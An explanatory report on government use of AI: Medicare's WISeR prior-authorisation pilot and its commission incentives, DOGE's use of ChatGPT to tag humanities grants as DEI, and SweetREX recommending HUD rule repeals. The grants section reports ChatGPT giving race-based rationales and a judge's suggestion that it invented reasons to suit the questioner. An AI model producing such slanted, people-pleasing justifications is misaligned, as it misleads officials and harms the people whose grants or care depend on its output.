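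### One request, from the doctor to the appeal

The six companies are Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington state and Zyter in Arizona. CMS planned to begin with 13 services and run the pilot until the end of 2031. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how the companies should handle a request.

When a doctor wants to give a Texas patient with back pain a steroid injection in the spine, the doctor sends the patient's records to Cohere Health, or to the regional contractor, which passes them on. Cohere first checks that the pilot covers the patient, the doctor and the treatment. If the patient's Medicare number is missing, Cohere dismisses the request without considering her medical condition, and the doctor has to start again.

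The company then compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules, using its clinicians and what the guide calls "enhanced technology". Under the guide, each company decides what its software does. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it for 120 days. The guide does not require a clinician to confirm an approval, but before the company refuses a request, one of its clinicians must review it and confirm that it does not meet the rules. The company should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

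A refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. The doctor can add evidence and resubmit the request as often as necessary, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. But the company that refused the request also decides the resubmission.

An independent appeal is harder to reach. The doctor must first give the injection without approval and bill Medicare. Once the regional contractor denies the claim, the doctor or the patient can use Medicare's ordinary appeals process, which starts with the contractor and can eventually reach a judge. If the doctor will not treat the patient without knowing who will pay, there is no claim to appeal. She has the same appeal rights as before the pilot, but someone has to risk the cost of the treatment to use them.

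Doctors can also skip prior authorisation, treat the patient and send in the bill. The contractor then holds back the payment while the company reviews the case, and denies the claim if the doctor doesn't supply records within 45 days. So the review is difficult to avoid, although CMS describes prior authorisation as optional. A doctor can earn an exemption by submitting at least ten requests and having at least 90% approved. The first exemptions were due to start in July 2026.

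### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays a company 25% of the estimated saving for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. That rate is more than twice the highest that Concentrix received. It comes from CMS's guide, which the agency revised in December 2025 after amending its agreements with the companies. EFF's complaint put the share at up to 20%.

CMS estimates the saving from its recent average spending on the same service in the same area, including most other items that doctors billed for the same visit but excluding what patients paid themselves. It then subtracts a percentage for claims that its contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the companies are not paid for savings that Medicare would have made anyway. Finally, it adjusts the payment for quality.

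The company loses the payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if somebody wins an appeal. The amount it can expect for a refusal is therefore:

expected pay = company's share × value of the service × (1 − chance of reversal) × quality adjustment

Suppose Medicare spends an average of $4,000 on a procedure, and contractors refused 10% of claims for it in 2025. The value falls to $3,600, and the company's 25% share is $900. The quality adjustment is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns between 60% and 84%, and 90% for anything lower. These are the average payments for different decisions, before the company's costs:

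| Company's decision | Pay with the best quality score | Pay with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a treatment that meets the rules | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses a treatment that does not meet the rules | $900 | $810 |
| Wrongly refuses, with a 50% chance of reversal | $450 | $405 |
| Wrongly refuses, and nobody challenges it | $900 | $810 |

A vendor earns as much from a wrong refusal that nobody challenges as from a correct one, whether the patient did not need the procedure or gave up on getting it. Even if doctors overturned nine out of ten wrong refusals, the vendor would still earn an average of $90 on each, and it earns nothing for a correct approval.

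The quality adjustment does little to change this. A company with 1,000 lasting refusals would earn $900,000 with the best quality score and $810,000, or 90% as much, with no quality points at all. It could make up the $90,000 difference with another 112 refusals that nobody overturned. CMS's Data Reporting Guide, which EFF obtained through its lawsuit, confirms that low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10% (Cohen, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, EFF, 2026).

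A company may refuse a request because of a technical error or insufficient information, regardless of whether the patient needs the treatment. The guide's conditions for payment do not exclude these refusals, as long as the request included a few basic details such as the patient's Medicare number. CMS's shorter summary of the payment rules describes payable refusals as refusals of requests that don't meet the coverage rules, so the agency may not have meant to pay for refusals over missing paperwork. Either way, the company loses the payment if the doctor supplies what was missing and wins approval within 120 days.

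### How CMS defends the design

CMS answers its critics in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, which says that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers or how much it pays for treatment, and that the companies must apply the existing coverage rules. An appropriately licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit requests without limit and discuss each resubmission with a clinician. Patients and doctors keep their appeal rights, and if an appeal succeeds, the company loses its payment or has to return it.

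CMS also argues that the companies have a financial reason to get decisions right the first time. A company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits, and it must cover the cost of every review. CMS says it will audit decisions regularly, and it can require a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

These safeguards make it unprofitable to refuse everything. In the example above, handling three resubmissions and a conversation between doctors could easily use up most of the $450 that a company expects from a contested refusal. The deterrent is weaker when a doctor has too few staff to contest the refusal, or a patient decides to live with the pain, because the company then keeps the full payment without further work.

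The coverage rules are unchanged, as promised, but reviewers can apply them more or less strictly. For example, a rule may require evidence that simpler treatments have failed, and two reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much is enough. GAO similarly found that a new decision-maker, new technology and a new way of paying for reviews could change which claims succeed, even though the coverage criteria stayed the same.

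CMS's strongest defence is its rule that a clinician must confirm every refusal, but those clinicians work for the companies that earn the commission. The guide sets no minimum review time and does not require clinicians to form an opinion before seeing the software's recommendation. EFF cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

### A launch that the companies were not ready for

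CMS announced the pilot at the end of June 2025 and started it about six months later. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned the agency that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and a lack of time to test the system with doctors and hospitals. Innovaccer wrote that, since CMS would not delay the start, it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready, which it called "the only path available".

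Automatic approval protects patients from wrongful refusals, but it also removes the check that CMS had hired the company to perform. Nor did automatic approval guarantee a fast answer. Innovaccer missed the 5 January deadline to open its online portal, then missed CMS's extended deadline of 5 February. In March, doctors in Ohio complained of long waits and poor communication. One had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare attaches to each request, and said that patients were having to cancel operations in the meantime. Others described patients in tears because they were in pain and had heard nothing. In April, Innovaccer was still building and testing parts of the system.

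Other companies had similar trouble. CMS wrote to four of the six between January and March. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of further records from the lawsuit in October, including CMS's letters. Hanson describes the letters in detail.

On 6 February CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and replied that it had resolved most of the causes. On 20 February CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer over the missing portal and threatened to withhold payments. A week later CMS wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had not sent any decision letters to doctors or patients. Zyter replied that it had joined the pilot about a month after the others, that the problems were technical and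 that they had not affected its clinical reviews.

CMS went further in its 17 March letter to Virtix. It complained that some decision letters were blank or lacked information, and it doubted, from the company's pattern of refusals, that Virtix was applying CMS guidance. The release did not include written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

The companies also missed their deadlines. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report that EFF obtained. In Washington state, where Virtix reviews requests, the state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. The hospitals reported that patients who used to have a procedure within about two weeks were now waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Hospitals had an interest in criticising the pilot, but the internal status reports also recorded widespread delays.

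The extra steps could mean a lot of travelling for patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who for years had driven two and a half hours each way for a regular spinal injection. In February he made the trip only to learn that he now needed approval. He returned about a month later for the injection, bringing his total driving to 10 hours. His clinic then asked him to make a third trip to fill out a form about how he felt, and he decided not to go.

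By early September CMS had ordered Virtix by letter to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's client note. Healthcare Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* called the letter the agency's first acknowledgment that the pilot had failed, but the October records showed that CMS had been writing to the companies about serious problems since the pilot's first weeks without telling the public.

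CMS noticed the failures early and pressured the companies, as HMRC had done with Concentrix. It also postponed reviews of two services in April, deep brain stimulation and a type of spinal surgery, to allow more time to prepare. But it kept the pilot running in all six states, and months after its first letter to Virtix it was still trying to get the company to answer on time.

### Is the AI to blame?

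Most of this evidence concerns a rushed launch. A missing portal, unsent letters and a late tracking number would have held up patients even if experienced doctors had made every decision. In Ohio, the company planned to approve everything, so an algorithm's medical judgment can hardly explain delays during that period. CMS might have avoided many of these problems by testing the full process with a few hospitals before the launch.

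The approval figures are more relevant to the AI. The Washington Post reported that in Texas, 62% of requests were approved initially, and 84% of all requests had been approved after a physician reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first. This suggests that the first stage was a poor guide to what Medicare covers, and that the physicians were not simply confirming its results.

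How worrying this is depends on when the physicians stepped in, which the published accounts do not make clear. If they reviewed the requests before any refusal letters went out, the Texas process worked as CMS intended, with software approving the easy cases and people deciding the rest. If they stepped in only after a refusal, more than a third of requests were initially refused, and doctors had to fight for approvals their patients should have had at the start. *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), by the Medicare Policy Initiative, a research group at Georgetown University, also cautions that the figures cover a short period in one state.

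According to EFF's complaint, Medicare Advantage plans approve more than 92% of requests, which is higher than even the 84% figure, but they review a much wider range of treatments. CMS chose services for the pilot that it suspected doctors were overusing, so a lower approval rate could mean that its suspicion was right.

Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The total is hard to interpret on its own. Virtix's rate is more troubling because CMS had questioned the company's pattern of refusals. Still, the refusals could be partly due to unsuitable treatments, incomplete paperwork, strict software, clinicians who agreed with it too readily, or the commission.

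To separate these causes, an auditor would need to know what the software recommended in each case, what the clinician decided and the result of any resubmission or appeal. The companies must keep documents that support their decisions, and for claims reviewed after treatment they must send the contractor a log of the review, but the participant guide does not specifically require them to record the software's recommendation. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the companies' systems for accuracy, bias or invented information. After the first release of records, EFF reported that little was still known about the AI.

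In November, researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota published the first study of the pilot's effect on care. They found an immediate and significant drop in the use of the services it covers, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). They could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, though CMS could take the drop as a sign of success. The drop may also include patients whose doctors decided that requesting approval was not worth the trouble. Those patients would not appear in any count of refusals.

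### The lawsuit, the auditors and Congress

On 29 January 2026, EFF asked CMS under the Freedom of Information Act for the pilot's agreements with the companies, its payment rules, and any tests or audits of the software. CMS acknowledged the request but missed the legal deadlines, which were 10 days to decide whether to speed up the request and 20 working days to respond in full. On 24 March its website still listed the expected response date as "Undetermined", and EFF sued the next day.

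The first release, in September, ran to about 1,000 pages, and the second, in October, added more than 800. EFF has published the agreements with all six companies, weekly status reports, CMS actuaries' estimate of the pilot's impact, and 66 companies' applications to take part. This check worked, but doctors and patients learned only in the autumn about letters that CMS had written in the winter, and they needed a lawsuit to see the full terms of the companies' work.

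In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked GAO whether the notice that launched the pilot was a "rule". Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then cancel it through a faster procedure that avoids the usual obstacles in the Senate. CMS had not sent Congress the notice. The health department, which includes CMS, argued that the notice was only guidance and that the pilot was voluntary and left patients' rights unchanged.

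GAO rejected these arguments in decision B-337994 of 12 May 2026. It explained that guidance can also be a rule, and that taking part was voluntary for the companies but largely involuntary for doctors in the six states. The Act exempts procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders, so GAO also had to consider whether the pilot qualified for that exemption.

GAO relied partly on a 1982 case, *National Association of Home Health Agencies v. Schweiker*. The health secretary had required some home care agencies, which could previously deal with the government directly, to send their Medicare claims to an intermediary. A federal appeals court held that this substantially affected the agencies' rights. GAO concluded that the WISeR notice similarly "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional contractors to the technology companies. The contractors still formally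 approve or deny each claim, but they have to follow the companies' decisions.

GAO also considered the companies' commission. Medicare already paid some auditors a share of the money they recovered, but those auditors examined claims only after Medicare had paid them. The new companies can stop a payment, and often the treatment, in advance. GAO acknowledged that nobody yet knew how the pilot would affect decisions, and it noted that clinicians must make the final decision on refusals. It considered the possible effects because an agency has to report a rule before the results are known.

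In practice, GAO's decision gave Congress a chance to vote. It did not find the transfer of authority unlawful or order CMS to stop, and it did not apply the private nondelegation test. The pilot looks weaker under that test than the telecommunications fund did, because no CMS official has to approve a refusal before it takes effect.

Democrats introduced resolutions to repeal the pilot in both chambers on 20 May, and in June they wrote to CMS to demand more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). On 16 July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up the repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The repeal would also have needed the signature of the president, whose own administration created the programme.

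Some House Republicans disagreed. In June the Republican-controlled Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot or anything similar in Original Medicare. The bill stalled, and a temporary spending law kept the pilot going. That law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to block funding before a new Congress, with Democrats in charge of both chambers, meets on 3 January.

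CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. An internal plan from June 2025 discussed extending the pilot to cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, and noted that some requests for these services would need an urgent answer.

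## ChatGPT and SweetREX in US agencies: cancelled grants and reviewed rules

Medicare's pilot requires a clinician to review a request before a company refuses it, but in April 2025 two officials in their twenties cancelled more than 1,400 federal humanities grants without reading the applications. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump created in January 2025, and used ChatGPT to produce many of their reasons. DOGE also used an AI tool called SweetREX to review regulations for repeal. Under American law, agencies are expected to make such decisions themselves and explain them, so both cases test whether they still do so when a model reads the documents for them.

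In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the grant cancellations unlawful. Her 143-page opinion drew on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so the public knows far more about the cancellations than about SweetREX.

### How the endowment awards and ends grants

Congress founded the National Endowment for the Humanities in 1965 to support research, teaching and preservation in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. The president appoints its chairperson with the Senate's consent, and a council of 26 private citizens advises on applications. With narrow exceptions, the chairperson must wait for the council's recommendation before approving or rejecting an application. Outside experts and staff also review applications before the chairperson decides. Chairpersons have followed the council's recommendations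 more than 90% of the time.

Congress gave the endowment much less discretion after it awards a grant. If a recipient substantially fails to do what the money was for, the chairperson may consider that when reviewing its later applications or stop it from using the endowment's name. A general federal regulation lets agencies end grants that no longer serve their priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked at the endowment for about two decades, could remember only a couple of terminations, and those recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

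### What DOGE asked ChatGPT

In his first weeks in office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. The endowment's staff rated the connection of grants awarded since President Biden took office in 2021 with these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A".

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the endowment's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "N/A".

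Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked each time, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no followed by a brief explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and the government later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection was enough for a yes, and the 120-character limit left no room to weigh a project's features against each other. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered yes for a whaling museum's new pavilion, because the museum had promised an "inclusive" experience, and for digitising old tapes of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion.

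McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have invented reasons because Fox's repeated requests implied he wanted them. This is a guess, and the wording of the question is enough to explain most of the results.

Fox copied the answers into his spreadsheets as "DEI Rationales", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman. DOGE marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 carried a DEI label. DOGE cancelled several hundred others because the Biden administration had awarded them.

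Cavanaugh agreed under oath that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so a grant was cancelled if ChatGPT labelled it as related to DEI. Other grants had little protection, because DOGE was cancelling about 97% of the grants on its lists. For many projects, ChatGPT probably supplied a reason for a cancellation that DOGE would have made anyway.

### A chairman who could only recommend

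On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale showed that it had no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected McDonald's recommendation.

The day before, Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and that it would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later admitted that neither the White House nor its budget office had pressured them, and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

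Fox sent the termination notices himself, from an email address outside the endowment, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The letters referred to the president's agenda but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so recipients could not learn from them why DOGE had picked their projects. The letters also stated that the grants materially failed to comply with their terms, although DOGE had not checked compliance.

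McDonald said in his deposition that he had been the "final decider". But he had not known that ChatGPT wrote the rationales, and he could not explain why DOGE kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. When lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that several made no sense.

Fox defended some of the answers that McDonald rejected. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873. Fox said the film was properly labelled DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". He also defended the label on a film about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. He said he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race.

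Fox was the human in the process, but he collected ChatGPT's answers without checking them. The government could not point to a single case in which he disagreed with a DEI rationale and kept the grant. In the Texas part of Medicare's pilot, by contrast, physicians approved many of the requests that had not passed at first.

### Getting hold of the evidence

When a court reviews an agency's action, the agency must produce the administrative record, which is the material its decision-makers considered. The record the government first produced had 27 documents and contained no information about DOGE's role, the criteria for choosing grants or the use of AI.

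In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had been able to gather evidence, McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations on free-speech grounds. But she held that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to prove DOGE had acted without authority. In December she ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence. The government then handed over about 3,700 further documents, and the plaintiffs questioned the main participants under oath. Based on this evidence, McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions and had no power to do so.

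Discovery was slow and bad-tempered. In February 2026 McMahon told the parties she was "quite tired of your discovery disputes" and ordered the government to produce its documents, even on a public holiday. The plaintiffs later posted videos of the depositions on YouTube, and the government asked her to order their removal. She first ordered the plaintiffs to take the videos back, then denied the government's request, partly because the videos showed officials discussing their public work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

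Some records were permanently lost because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used the messaging app Signal, and their messages had been automatically deleted. McMahon criticised the practice but declined to punish the government for it, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case. Grantees with fewer resources than the national scholarly associations that brought the case might never have learned of ChatGPT's role.

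### What the ruling rests on

Press accounts emphasised different parts of the ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* began with DOGE's lack of legal authority, while ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) emphasised the use of race and gender. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a client note from the law firm Feldesman, discussed the AI first, under a heading about the court's criticism of its use. CBS News reported both the lack of authority and the use of ChatGPT.

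McMahon gave three independent grounds for her decision, and none of them is that the government used AI:

| Ground | Length | Part played by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE had no legal authority over the grants | About 27 pages | Some of the evidence that DOGE, not the chairman, drew up the lists |
| DOGE penalised views linked to DEI, and links to the Biden administration | About 25 pages | Much of the evidence on DEI, almost none on the Biden link |
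| DOGE selected grants by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics | About 16 pages | Much of the evidence, alongside Fox's keyword searches |

The ruling on authority did not depend on how carefully Fox and Cavanaugh reviewed the applications. Congress gave the funding decisions to the chairperson and no role to DOGE, and even Trump's executive orders described DOGE's teams as advisers to agency heads. McMahon called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf".

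But this ground could have been much weaker if McDonald, the chairman, had looked at the list and approved it. The government could then have argued that DOGE had only advised him, much as the telecommunications regulator accepts a private company's figures. His objections, and DOGE's refusal to listen to them, made it clear that DOGE was deciding.

His approval would not have made the cancellations constitutional. McMahon held that the endowment pays for scholars' own speech, not for government messages, so officials may not withdraw a grant because they dislike the view it expresses. She added that DOGE had faulted grants for something Congress had asked for, since the statute directs the endowment to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage". She also found it unlawful to cancel grants because they were associated with a previous president.

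Two projects for veterans illustrate the ruling on discrimination. One offered discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT's answer was yes. The other offered discussions of war literature to veterans and others in West Texas, and the answer was no, because the project "focuses on veterans". People could see what had made the difference without knowing how ChatGPT worked.

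McMahon directly decided one question about AI, which was whether the government was responsible for ChatGPT's classifications. The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any objectionable classification, and that Fox had used the answers only to inform his own rationale. She replied, "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the answers became the government's own for constitutional purposes.

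This part of the ruling is only a few pages long, but other agencies may need it most. An official who adopts a model's discriminatory classification cannot blame the model or the firm that built it. McMahon did not rule out using a chatbot to read grant descriptions, and she did not say how much checking would be enough.

### The government's other arguments

The government argued that an elected administration may change its spending priorities and need not subsidise every kind of speech. It relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to keep abortion counselling out of a federally funded family-planning programme. McMahon accepted that a new administration may prefer different projects in future. But in *Rust* officials were applying a limit that Congress had written into the law, and the endowment's statute contained no limit on DEI.

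The government also defended the cancellations as a way to reward merit and reduce waste. But DOGE had not compared the merit of any projects, and McMahon could not see how the race or religion of a project's subjects measured waste.

The government's most promising argument was that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Under the Tucker Act, that court hears contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000, and the government treated the cancelled grants as contract disputes. In 2025 the Supreme Court had provisionally accepted similar arguments in emergency orders about education and health research grants. Judge McMahon distinguished those orders because the plaintiffs before her relied on the Constitution and the limits on DOGE's power, and were not asking her to order payment.

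Because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds, the judge did not decide their claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. She has therefore not ruled on whether an agency acts arbitrarily when it cancels a grant because of a one-line answer from a chatbot, although the facts were well suited to deciding that question.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and not to give the money to anyone else on the basis of those notices. She did not order it to pay the grants, so recipients may have to go to the Court of Federal Claims to get the money. The ruling came late for some recipients. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant to write about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in antiquities. According to her complaint, the endowment required her to take a year's leave. The grant year ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling.

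The government had 60 days to appeal. The Supreme Court's emergency orders would give it a serious argument about jurisdiction, and the ruling on DOGE's authority is also vulnerable. In 2025 the Supreme Court emphasised that such claims succeed only if officials exceed their powers and break a specific prohibition in a statute, and the endowment's statute is much more detailed about awarding grants than about ending them. McMahon answered that Congress had given DOGE no power over the endowment. The government had made this hard to dispute by telling the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

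The plaintiffs separately appealed McMahon's dismissal of their claims about the closing of the endowment's offices and programmes. The federal appeals court in New York scheduled the argument for 29 May 2026, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), an announcement by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs.

### SweetREX and the burden of disagreeing

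Repealing a regulation can affect everyone it protects or restricts, while cancelling a grant affects one project. In the summer of 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received a slide presentation about SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini model and is named after its creator, a third-year economics undergraduate. *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, describes how DOGE used the tool.

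The administration wanted to eliminate half of all federal rules by January 2026. DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations, and reportedly to write all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders and other financial firms. HUD staff could respond to the model's recommendations, but officials presumed they were correct, and employees who disagreed had to justify their objections in writing.

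Suppose the model recommends repealing a rule that makes landlords in a subsidy scheme repair broken heating within two days. An employee who agrees doesn't have to write anything, but one who thinks the rule keeps tenants safe has to find the evidence and draft a memo. She may have forty more sections to review that week, and may accept some recommendations she doubts because she can't write forty memos.

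Agencies have good reason to use a model to search their thousands of pages of old regulations. It could find duplicates, outdated references and requirements that Congress has since removed, and staff could then check its suggestions. But HUD's process is worrying because the presumption makes it easier to accept a repeal than to question it.

HUD's process also reverses the legal requirement. Under *State Farm*, the airbag case, an agency must justify repealing a rule, but HUD staff would give written reasons only for the rules they wanted to keep. The department would still have to explain each final repeal to the public, though its lawyers might have to work out the reasons after the model had in effect made the choice.

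### Can an agency explain a model it bought?

Goodwin and Salem also raise an objection that does not depend on HUD's presumption. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, but nobody can reliably tell which factors a large language model weighed in making a recommendation, or how heavily. Goodwin and Salem argue that if an agency follows a recommendation based on an improper factor, it has unknowingly relied on that factor too.

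Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this. Salem points out in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* that a model's explanation may not be the actual basis for its answer. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that had learned from mostly male résumés and penalised any containing the word "women's". The company tried to remove the bias but could not be sure it had succeeded. Language models also learn from internet forums and social media, where racist remarks are common, and an official who openly consulted such remarks would clearly be acting unlawfully.

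Buying the model makes matters worse, because the vendor usually keeps its design and training data secret. Goodwin and Salem trace this to purchasing law. A 1994 statute pushed agencies to buy commercial products wherever possible, through a quick procedure in Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. Under Part 12, a vendor does not have to give the government more rights than other customers get, so it can refuse an agency's request for training data or audit logs.

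They conclude that an agency generally cannot buy a model this way, use it to make rules and still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act. They propose using Part 15, a slower procedure in which agencies negotiate the terms, including disclosure and audits. In their view, White House guidance on buying AI has not solved the problem because it binds agencies but not vendors.

Salem cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that federal use of generative AI increased ninefold from 2023 to 2024. More than half of the agencies the office examined mostly bought generative AI products instead of building their own.

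Goodwin and Salem are right that vendors' secrecy makes an agency's work harder to check, but their conclusion is too strong. Training data would show what a model learned from, but not why it recommended repealing a particular heating rule. Goodwin and Salem acknowledge that the same difficulty exists when the government builds the model itself. Part 15 could get an agency more information, but no contract can get it an explanation that the vendor does not have.

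The grants case also shows how much a court can learn without the vendor's help. The plaintiffs needed Fox's question, ChatGPT's answers and the emails about what he did with them, all of which the government held. They did not need ChatGPT's training data. Salem gives a similar example from Arkansas, which hired a software company in 2016 to build an algorithm for assessing disabled people's needs. The algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems", a mistake anyone could see by comparing the result with the patient.

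Hidden bias is harder to catch. ChatGPT's one-line rationales often mentioned race or religion openly, but a better-written recommendation might mention only costs and legal citations. Testers can sometimes expose a hidden factor by changing one detail and running the model again, as happened by accident with the two veterans' projects. This is easier with a thousand similar grants than with a thousand different regulations, and it requires access to the same version of the model. A contract could help secure that access, so agencies may gain more by negotiating for access and logs than for training data.

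### Would a court look behind the published reasons?

One reply to Goodwin and Salem is that a court reviews the reasons an agency gives for a rule, not the tool that produced the first draft. Agencies have long relied on consultants, interns and economic models that few officials fully understand. If HUD's staff checked a draft written by Gemini against the evidence, answered the public's comments and adopted the reasoning as their own, the rule would probably have as good a chance in court as one they had written themselves.

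Salem raises this reply himself. The Clean Air Act bars officials from considering costs when they set national air quality standards, but they might still do so, even unconsciously. Courts cannot read officials' minds, so they check that the agency followed proper procedure and gave adequate reasons. Salem answers that courts accept this compromise because people are unavoidable in government, whereas AI is optional. He adds that officials swear an oath, and that civil service and whistleblower protections help them speak candidly.

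The point that AI is optional proves little, because consultants are optional too. The argument about safeguards is stronger, but it depends on what the people around the model do. An official who adopts a recommendation has still sworn an oath and can still object. HUD's process weakened that safeguard by making objections burdensome, and would have done so whoever had written the software.

Courts sometimes question whether an agency's stated reasons are the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the evidence showed that the government's explanation, enforcing voting rights law, was contrived. McMahon relied on that case when she ordered the government to produce the missing records about the humanities grants. She held that the record must include everything decision-makers considered, directly or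 indirectly, and one gap she identified was that it contained nothing about generative AI.

By the same reasoning, SweetREX's recommendations should be in the record in any challenge to a repeal based on them. An agency would probably object that the recommendations are part of its internal deliberations. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to regulations, has held that such deliberations normally stay out of the record unless there are signs of bad faith. A presentation showing that staff had to justify disagreeing with the software might help challengers overcome that objection. However, a judge in another case would not have to follow McMahon.

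A recommendation from SweetREX is not a final agency action, so nobody can sue over it until the agency repeals the rule. Goodwin and Salem cite no case in which a court struck down a rule because a model had recommended or drafted it, and their argument is a prediction about how the law should apply. If such a case reaches a judge, the best evidence may be the written objections that HUD employees had to file, provided the department has kept them.

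## The UK Financial Conduct Authority and Palantir

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) hired Palantir, an American data analytics company, in early 2026 to test software for searching the regulator's files. This was a more limited role than ChatGPT had at DOGE, where it helped decide which grants to cancel. The contract gave Palantir no power to investigate or punish anybody. But the files contain information that firms must hand over and the FCA must keep confidential, so MPs wanted to know who could see it and who would check.

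### What the FCA must do and must keep secret

The FCA supervises banks, insurers, investment firms and the markets they trade in. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it must try to make those markets work well, in particular by protecting consumers, promoting competition and protecting the integrity of the financial system, which includes keeping criminals from using it. In 2023 Parliament added a secondary objective of helping the economy grow and compete internationally. The Act leaves the FCA free to choose most of its tools, so it needs no special authority to buy search software.

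The duty of confidentiality is much stricter. The FCA can compel firms to provide information and documents, but section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars it from disclosing confidential information about anyone's business or affairs without the consent of the person who supplied it and the person it concerns. The ban also binds anyone who obtains the information from the FCA, and section 352 makes a breach a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Treasury regulations allow disclosures that help the FCA do its job, so a contractor can lawfully receive the information but must also keep it confidential.

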